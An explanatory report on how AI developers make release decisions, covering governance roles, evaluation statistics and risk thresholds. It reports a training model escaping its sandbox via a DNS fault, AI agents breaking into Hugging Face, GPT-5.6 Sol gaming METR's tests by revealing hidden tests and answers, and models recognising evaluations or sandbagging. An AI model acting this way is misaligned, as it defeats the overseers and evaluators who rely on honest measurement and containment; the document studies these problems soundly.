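# Risk dashboards and threshold memos for AI deployment decisions

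## Who decides on a release, and what reaches them

Before an AI developer releases a new model, its technical staff test the model for dangerous abilities. A few senior people then decide what to do with the model, working mostly from summaries. A risk dashboard is a regularly updated display of test results, protective measures and incidents. A threshold memo covers whether the model has reached a level of ability that calls for stronger protection, the evidence for that conclusion, and what should follow. Developers give these memos names such as Capabilities Report or Risk Report. Either a dashboard or a memo may include a risk rating, a word or colour such as "low" or amber expressing an overall judgement.

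The companies largely wrote the rules for this process themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contained some accountability provision, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. California now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework of this kind. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Californian act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

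### What the decision can be

A developer can offer a model to everyone without special terms, or attach conditions. OpenAI attached conditions to Astra, its flagship model of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with suitable tools and access the model can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human guiding it step by step. OpenAI therefore rated it "Critical", the higher of two levels on its cybersecurity scale, and required stronger protections for the release.

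Restricted access is a tighter choice. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which OpenAI gave to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. This ability is as valuable to thieves as it is to defenders. The two models have the same rating but were released on different terms, so the rating alone does not determine how a model is released.

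A developer can also delay a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The same post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. A developer can therefore keep a model at the internal stage, where only its employees use it. Internal use still carries risk, because employees can connect the model to the wider internet, the company's chat system and its code, and OpenAI treats the risk as higher once they do.

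The most drastic option is to halt training. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training used a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses, to get limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, which would put the first decision well before any discussion of a launch.

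Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a finer scale for deployment, from internal use through limited and controlled deployment to closed and open release. A controlled deployment reaches a set percentage of a product's users before the rest. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can copy them. The developer can't recall those copies, even if it withdraws the model from its own servers.

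### Who recommends, who decides, who oversees

Evaluators design and run the tests and write up the results. Safety advisers judge what the results mean and recommend a course of action. An executive decides, and the board of directors oversees the executive. Outside reviewers examine some of the work. The frameworks differ in how strictly they separate these roles.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews each covered deployment and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The group has no veto. Leadership appoints its members and chair, and can decide without its participation. A board committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also has an oversight role for EU purposes.

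Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal subject experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues comment on it. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final determination and afterwards inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints part of the board. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is the clearest example in the table below of a decision executives cannot make alone. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so a given launch may rest on an update to an older assessment.

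At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessment, and research or product teams review the risk that remains after protections. The framework is a little unclear about who then approves a deployment. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director may approve it, but in another the approval is the Chief AI Officer's. Under the first passage, the Director could both run the risk assessment and sign off the release.

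| Developer and version | Recommends | Decides | Oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board's Safety and Security Committee; the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve in some cases |
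| Google DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta, version 2 | Director of Alignment and Risk, with research and product teams | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Board of directors |

Google DeepMind's policy does contain accountability provisions, by METR's count, but the holders of the roles are unconfirmed and the row stays open.

The OpenAI row may also change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its framework. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In its November post, OpenAI keeps the advisory group and the board committee but writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas the 2025 text made the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment.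 The looser wording could be casual phrasing in a blog post that also covers training and internal use, or it could equally mean a smaller role for the advisers.

Outside reviewers have gained access in the past few months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment. They report what they find, but OpenAI still makes the release decision. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell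 it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that submission, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Under the current policy, an outside objection would often arrive too late to affect the executives' decision. Anthropic intends to work toward finishing the outside review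 before the board and the trust hold theirs.

### What counts as evidence

A threat model describes a path from a model's capability to a harm. For example, a criminal who wants a ransom from a hospital asks the model to find a flaw in the hospital's network, the model writes code to exploit it, and the code locks the patient records, so doctors cannot see what their patients are taking. An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. In this case, it might give the model a mock network to break into. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability, such as by using good tools and repeated attempts, because a determined criminal would do the same. A safeguard is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place.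 The criminal may still get around the filter or steal a copy of the model that has no safeguards.

Suppose a developer gives a hypothetical model called Larch a cyber test of staged break-ins, and Larch solves 30% of its attempts. The developer had set the warning level at 35% in advance. At that score, it would treat Larch as possibly having reached a dangerous level of ability.

Larch's 30% score is evidence of its capability. OpenAI tests capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, so the score doesn't measure whether the version customers use would agree to help a criminal. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because people keep finding better tools and methods for getting work out of a model.

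Behavioural evidence is about what a model tends to do, including when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if a model can recognise the test. Anthropic declines to guarantee its future standards on misalignment partly because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

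Evidence about safeguards comes from attempts to defeat them, how often monitors catch misuse, and how quickly staff close a known gap. OpenAI once checked safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the protections switched on, but dropped the method in 2025 and called it flawed. A low score on the second run may show only that the filter caught the test questions as worded, and an attacker who spends a week rephrasing them might still get through.

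Real incidents can belong to several of these categories. The model that reached the internet in September was able to find a way out (capability) and took it (behaviour), and the isolation around it failed (safeguards). If a dashboard listed the event under only one of these headings, readers would miss much of its significance.

### The developer and the deployer

A bank or hospital considering a released model faces a different decision. As a deployer, it worries mostly about local problems, such as whether the model will turn down sound borrowers or misread a chart. OpenAI's framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model can be far below every danger threshold and still be unfit for either use.

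The developer and the deployer also hold different evidence. The developer can test a version of the model without refusals, inspect the training data and watch for misuse across all its customers, but it knows little about any one hospital ward or loan office. The deployer knows its own cases and staff, and it can run the model alongside existing work before relying on it. It depends on what the developer publishes for the rest. It normally receives the model with safeguards already on, so it cannot repeat the developer's most important capability tests.

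A dispute over American air traffic shows how little public evidence there can be about an AI system's risks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced SMART, an AI-supported system that merges about 200 data streams to help staff foresee congestion, around Washington in September 2026 and extended it nationwide seven weeks later. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that 24 House Democrats then complained that they had received no substantive information proving that the agency had properly validated the system. The FAA had published figures on benefits, reporting that 180 flights were rerouted and saved an average of ten minutes each. Those figures don't show how often the system's advice is wrong or what happens if the software fails. The lawmakers' letter establishes only that they had not seen validation results, which the agency may well have.

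### Why the evidence shrinks on the way up

A full report on a frontier model can run to hundreds of pages, more than the executives deciding on a release can read in the hours they have. At two minutes a page, 200 pages take nearly seven hours, before any discussion. The length is hard to avoid because an Anthropic Risk Report has to set out threat models, capability and behaviour tests, and safeguards and their effectiveness for every model in scope, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

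People shorten the evidence in stages. OpenAI's staff compile the test results, with any observations they find noteworthy, into a report for the advisory group. The group sends leadership a recommendation with its reasons. The board's committee sees less detail and can ask for more. A tester may know that a tool kept crashing during the cyber test, which would make the score too low. The chief executive will hear about it only if several people in a row think it worth passing on.

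The public is the last to receive this information. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and publishes a version that discloses where it has made cuts; OpenAI and Meta also reserve the right to redact what they publish. Hardly any internal dashboards, memos or records of release meetings are public. Outsiders learn about them from the published frameworks and reports, from outside reviews, and by comparison with finance, spaceflight and nuclear regulation, where investigators have documented how similar summaries worked and failed.

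## From test runs to a result with stated uncertainty

Larch's developer chose 40 staged break-ins and ran the model 10 times on each. The model succeeded in 120 of the 400 attempts, or 30%. Different tasks, better tools or a stricter marking rule could have produced a different percentage for the same model, so the developer has to report how it got the figure and give a range that allows for luck.

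### Choosing the tasks and preparing the model

Testers start from the ability they want to measure, which for Larch is breaking into a computer network like a hospital's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), advises them to define that ability precisely in advance and justify why the chosen tasks represent it. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The International Network wrote the guidance for simpler automated tests than Larch's, but much of it also applies to tests in which a model uses tools over many steps. According to NIST, the American standards agency, testers in many evaluations of AI systems don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

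The network also warns that automatic marking leads testers to measure whatever a program can mark. A program can easily check whether Larch retrieved a hidden file from a mock computer network, but it is much harder to check whether a security team would have noticed the intrusion, which matters a lot to a real criminal.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers try different instructions, tools and amounts of reasoning, and keep what works. If they do this on the same tasks they later report results on, the method will be fitted to those tasks and the score will be too high. The network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the pool for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test, which testers don't look at until they have finished tuning. By that rule, if Larch's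 40 tasks are the final portion, the developer needed a pool of roughly 130 to 200 staged break-ins.

Testers also need to record the settings, because more reasoning effort generally raises scores and the same model can perform differently depending on which company's servers run it. A model's answers also vary from run to run, even with deliberate randomness set to zero, partly because of how the servers group requests. This is one reason to run each task several times.

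### Turning ten runs into one score

A program can mark a break-in as a success or failure. Testers often use another language model to mark open-ended answers, and the network asks them to check a sample of that model's marks against human judgements.

The developer then has to combine the ten runs of each task. If Larch solved 12 of the tasks every time and the other 28 never, its average would be 30%, and so would the share of tasks it solved at least once. If it instead solved every task in three of the ten runs, the average would still be 30%, but the share solved at least once would be 100%. That share is the better measure for an intruder who can keep trying unnoticed and needs only one success, while the average fits an intruder who gets locked out after one failure. Larch's developer uses the average, and its 35% warning level applies only to scores calculated that way.

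### How wide the interval should be

If the developer repeated the whole test, it probably wouldn't get exactly 120 successes again. A 95% confidence interval expresses this variation as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would include the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions.

The simplest method treats all 400 attempts as independent. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts. For Larch, √(0.3 × 0.7/400) is about 2.3 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 25.5% to 34.5%. By this calculation, the developer could report that Larch is below the warning level.

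But ten runs of one task aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. If Larch always solved 12 tasks and never solved the others, repeat runs would add no information, and the developer would have only 40 observations. If Larch had the same 30% chance on every task, all 400 attempts would count as separate observations. Most real tests lie between these extremes. Statisticians measure where a test lies using the within-task correlation, which is 0 when runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 when all runs of a task have the same result.

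The correction is a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, Larch's design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 400 attempts therefore carry about as much information as 400/5.5, or roughly 73, independent ones. The standard error grows to about 5.4 points and the interval to about 19.5–40.5%. This interval includes the 35% warning level, so the developer can no longer claim that Larch is below it.

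The 0.5 is invented, and a real developer would estimate it from its own logs. Larch's ratio of corrected to uncorrected standard error is 2.3, and corrections of this size do occur. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the two errors for Anthropic models on public tests whose questions come in related groups. The corrected error was about three times as large on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gave average ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 as the correlation rose. These corrections matter when ranking models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for them, warns that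 one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Two tests with the same average can also need different corrections. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tests, one on word problems about simple tables and one on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem, but their performance varied more between table problems, so repeated runs would add less information there than on the logic problems.

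Rerunning the same tasks is a poor way to narrow the interval. Miller splits the uncertainty into differences between tasks and randomness within each task, and extra runs reduce only the randomness. In his worked example, with difficulty spread evenly across questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The table below applies the same reasoning to Larch, assuming it scores 30% each time.

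| Test design | Within-task correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 10 runs each | 0 (all runs independent) | 25.5–34.5% |
| 40 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.5 | 19.5–40.5% |
| 40 tasks, 100 runs each | 0.5 | 19.9–40.1% |
| 160 tasks, 10 runs each | 0.5 | 24.7–35.3% |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | Not applicable | 25.5–34.5% |

Running the same tasks ten times as often barely changes the interval. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves its width, but the top is still slightly above 35%. At ten runs per task, the developer would need about 178 tasks to bring the top below the warning level. It could also justify the narrow interval by using its original 400 attempts on 400 different tasks, but building 360 more staged break-ins costs far more than rerunning the existing 40.

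The right interval also depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST's post summarises, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. If an executive cares only about these 40 break-ins, differences between tasks no longer add uncertainty, and Larch's interval shrinks to about 27–33%. An executive deciding on release needs the interval for the wider set, 19.5–40.5%, because criminals will attack networks other than the developer's 40 mock ones. The interval that treats all runs as independent is between these two in width, so it is wrong for both questions.

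Keller and colleagues also fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three tests. Mixed models estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. They can give narrower intervals for the wider set, but they require more assumptions. The fitting can also fail unnoticed. In a first version of the simulations described above, the software sometimes estimated both sources of variation as zero, which removed the correction for clustering.

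Miller's suggested format puts the standard error in brackets and adds the number of questions and groups. For Larch, that would be 30% (5.4), 400 attempts, 40 tasks. This fits in a memo table and would let a reader see that the developer had corrected for the repeated runs.

### When nothing happens in 300 runs

The standard formula fails when a test records no events. Suppose a developer gives a model 300 chances to switch off the software that monitors it, and it never does. With p at zero, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the developer had proved that the model would never do it.

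A better method is to find the highest true rate of misbehavior still reasonably compatible with a clean record. If the model misbehaves at a rate p, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p, which is close to 3/n for large n. For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. A model that misbehaved in one of every hundred such runs on average would still pass this test about one time in twenty.

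A rate of 1% could mean 10,000 incidents if customers gave the model a million such opportunities. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 runs without an incident. Clustering raises the bound here too. If the 300 runs came from 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the developer would have only 30 independent observations and the bound would be close to 10%.

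### Errors that more runs can't reduce

Everything so far concerns sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of tasks and runs. A test can also be wrong in the same direction every time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares two methods for estimating how often very small language models produce a particular rare output, with each method run five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated runs typically agreed to within about 25%, but one method's errors typically varied from target to target by a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000, depending on the setting. The agreement between runs was therefore a very misleading guide to that method's accuracy.

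Scoring decisions can produce errors just as large in tests of frontier models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

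METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with completing a large software project when it only found a hole in the test, which is a worrying but different skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time human work.

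The interval for the first estimate stops at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. An executive shown only "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" wouldn't know that a change in the marking rule could move the estimate outside that range, even though the range was calculated properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so rewriting the prompts might have produced a fourth figure.

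Weak elicitation usually lowers a capability score. Suppose a tool crashed during 80 of Larch's 400 attempts and the developer counted all 80 as failures. Larch would have solved 120 of the 320 attempts with working tools, or 37.5%, which is over the warning level. Somebody reading the logs might notice the crashes, but no statistical correction to the original 30% would reveal them.

Even a well-run test can miss something a model can do, so OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. It tests with the highest capability settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. If it planned to release a model's weights, it would also consider training the model further, as an attacker might. Success on a task shows that the model can do it, but even with these measures, a model that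 fails might succeed with another method or on another attempt.

The argument that a score is a lower bound concerns elicitation, but other errors can push the score above the model's real ability. The clearest is contamination, where test questions or answers get into the training data and the model does better than it would on unseen problems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that uses data developers can't see, partly for this reason. Tuning the method on the reported tasks also inflates the score.

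A test can also become saturated, which means the strongest models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. If Larch's successor solved 98% of the break-ins and the next model 99%, the developer would learn almost nothing about how much more dangerous the second one was. The developer would need harder tasks, and scores on those couldn't be compared with the long record of earlier scores.

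The tasks may also be a poor match for the threat. The 19.5–40.5% interval is calculated as if Larch's 40 tasks were a random draw from all the break-ins that matter, but no list of those break-ins exists. The mock networks might lack the old equipment found in hospitals, making them too hard, or have no security staff watching, making them too easy. Human judgements of difficulty are of limited help in balancing the set. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

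### Models that recognise the test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models in several ways whether each record came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

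The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three closed-model companies the newest model did best. Anthropic's models, for example, went from 0.76 to 0.89. The records of real use came from public sources and probably differ from any one company's traffic, so the exact figures may not carry over. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but nearly always did when asked where the interaction came from.

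Li and colleagues also measured an elicitation gap in the same experiments. Earlier researchers had picked one set of questions that worked well on a single model and used it on all the others. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model and found that the fixed set had understated the ability by up to 0.08, which is over half the difference between the best and worst of the 12 models.

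Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. The work they review offers some evidence on both points. Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and in Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 the share of runs with such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Other researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time. The International Network therefore asks testers to report any such remarks alongside the results, and not to treat their absence as proof that the model was unaware.

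When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect on its score depends on the kind of test. In a behavioural test, the model may behave unusually well, or unusually badly because it treats the simulation as having no consequences. In a capability test, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper estimate of what the model would score without it. Both depend on somebody noticing the sandbagging, and the second also requires guessing its size.

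METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring because the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents from its internal use. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also catch more serious tendencies. It added that a future model showing much less misconduct might be more worrying, because it could have learned to evade detection. The second point seems stronger than the first, because detecting overt misconduct is limited evidence that the same monitoring would detect carefully hidden misconduct.

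### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A test can rule out a danger if its tasks are easier than the harm itself. In the hospital attack, the criminal must get into the network, then spread through it and avoid detection long enough to finish. If a model with good tools can't get into a simple mock network, it can't do the whole job, so a low score can be good evidence of safety. A model that gets into every mock network might still fail at the later steps against a real hospital with staff trying to stop it, so a high score is a reason to investigate further.

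OpenAI's procedure has the same asymmetry. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies for the capability it cares about. If a model stays below the "indicative thresholds", OpenAI's term for warning levels like Larch's, the advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. A score above an indicative threshold shows only that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The group can then ask for "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, or laboratory studies for biological threats.

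This is hard to reconcile with treating every elicitation as a lower bound. A lower bound can't rule anything out by itself, because the true ability could be anywhere above it. The developer also needs an argument about how far the score could rise as tools improve during the life of the release, and a large enough gap below the warning level to absorb that rise. Larch's developer would need both even if it had run thousands of tasks and knew the 30% almost exactly. A five-point gap leaves little room for the tools to improve.

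A wide interval is acceptable if all of it is well below the dangerous level. In an earlier evaluation, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. The top of the range was nearly five times the bottom, yet METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to automating AI research or copying itself out of its developers' control. METR had also found no changes in the model's design or training incentives that were critical to those risks.

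Without a usable measurement, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

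Larch's test doesn't establish the danger, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the interval reaches 40.5%. The developer could build another 138 tasks and hope the score stays at 30%. Or it could ask security experts to attempt a realistic attack with Larch's help. That would cover the steps the mock break-ins leave out, but would probably yield too few attempts for a narrow interval.

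## How thresholds are set and justified

Larch's developer set the 35% warning level before running the test, but that doesn't show that 35% was sensible. A full justification would start from the harm the developer is willing to accept and work down to a test score and a set of protections. The table below sketches one for Larch, again with invented details.

| Step | Example for Larch | What it rests on |
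|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | The developer wants to prevent cyberattacks that kill more than 50 people | Judgement |
| Risk threshold | Releasing Larch may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year | Judgement |
| Threat model | A criminal gang uses Larch to shut down hospital networks | Expert judgement, with some data from past attacks |
| Capability threshold | Larch can carry out most of the attack for people without hacking skills | Judgement about which ability makes the difference |
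| Indicative threshold | Larch solves 35% of the staged break-ins | Measurement of the score, judgement about the level |
| Required safeguard | Attempts to get attack code past Larch's filter succeed less than 1% of the time | Measurement of the filter, judgement about the level |

Only the last two rows of the table contain quantities the developer can measure directly. A precise score there can't make up for a weak argument in the rows above.

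### How much harm, and how likely

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The outcomes they want to prevent vary a lot in scale. The entries for xAI and Google DeepMind below come from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who reviewed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Either company may have changed its wording since.

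| Framework | Harm it describes | Probability in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, for example | None |
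| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | None |

The damage figures in OpenAI's two frameworks differ by a factor of more than 100. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be a systemic risk under the newer framework but would fall far below the older one's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation for managing its most serious risks. An executive who reads that a model poses no risk of "severe harm" therefore needs to know which definition the writer used.

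None of these figures is a risk threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a limit on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. For example, a rule might say that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. With only the figure of 50 deaths, an executive can't tell whether a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths should block a release. OpenAI does estimate the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its definition doesn't include a probability it would accept.

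Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. On setting a risk tolerance, their term for the maximum risk a company will accept, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%. Many companies did better at describing the harm itself. Eight scored at least 25%, and Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. But no company combined severity with probability, and almost none sought outside guidance on its risk tolerance or explained why it departed from other industries' norms.

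One researcher scored the criteria on risk tolerance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. The reviewers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The study covers only published frameworks, so a company with careful but unpublished limits would score badly. It also checks whether a commitment is present without judging its quality, so a company could score well with a clear but reckless limit.

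The reviewers also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The newer definitions from Anthropic and OpenAI still include no probabilities, so the main finding seems to apply to them too.

### Why nuclear and aviation limits are hard to copy

Regulators in older industries publish probabilities. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries have a similar zone between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, in which the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

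Threshold levels are choices, and most regulators appear to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

The number of hazards a threshold covers also matters. US rocket launch regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI developer with separate limits for cyber and biological harm would likewise have to check that it could accept the combined risk.

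The older industries have a better way to check whether an operator meets the limit. An aircraft manufacturer can count how often a pump fails and combine that with the failure rates of other parts. Larch's developer would need to know how many gangs want to attack hospitals, how many would use Larch, how often they would succeed, and what they would have done without it. There are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on attackers. Attackers also change their methods when defences improve.

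A new model may also have abilities that its predecessor lacked. OpenAI cites this emergent complexity when it acknowledges that safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk) are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

An AI risk threshold also needs a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit a company's yearly planning, but a terrorist group might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, so a yearly threshold could miss that harm completely.

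The limit also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally favour measuring the risk a model adds to dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. But if each developer measures against the models already on the market, the total risk can grow without any single release breaking the limit. Ten releases that each added a 1 in 20,000 chance of a deadly attack would all meet Larch's limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they would add about 5 in 10,000.

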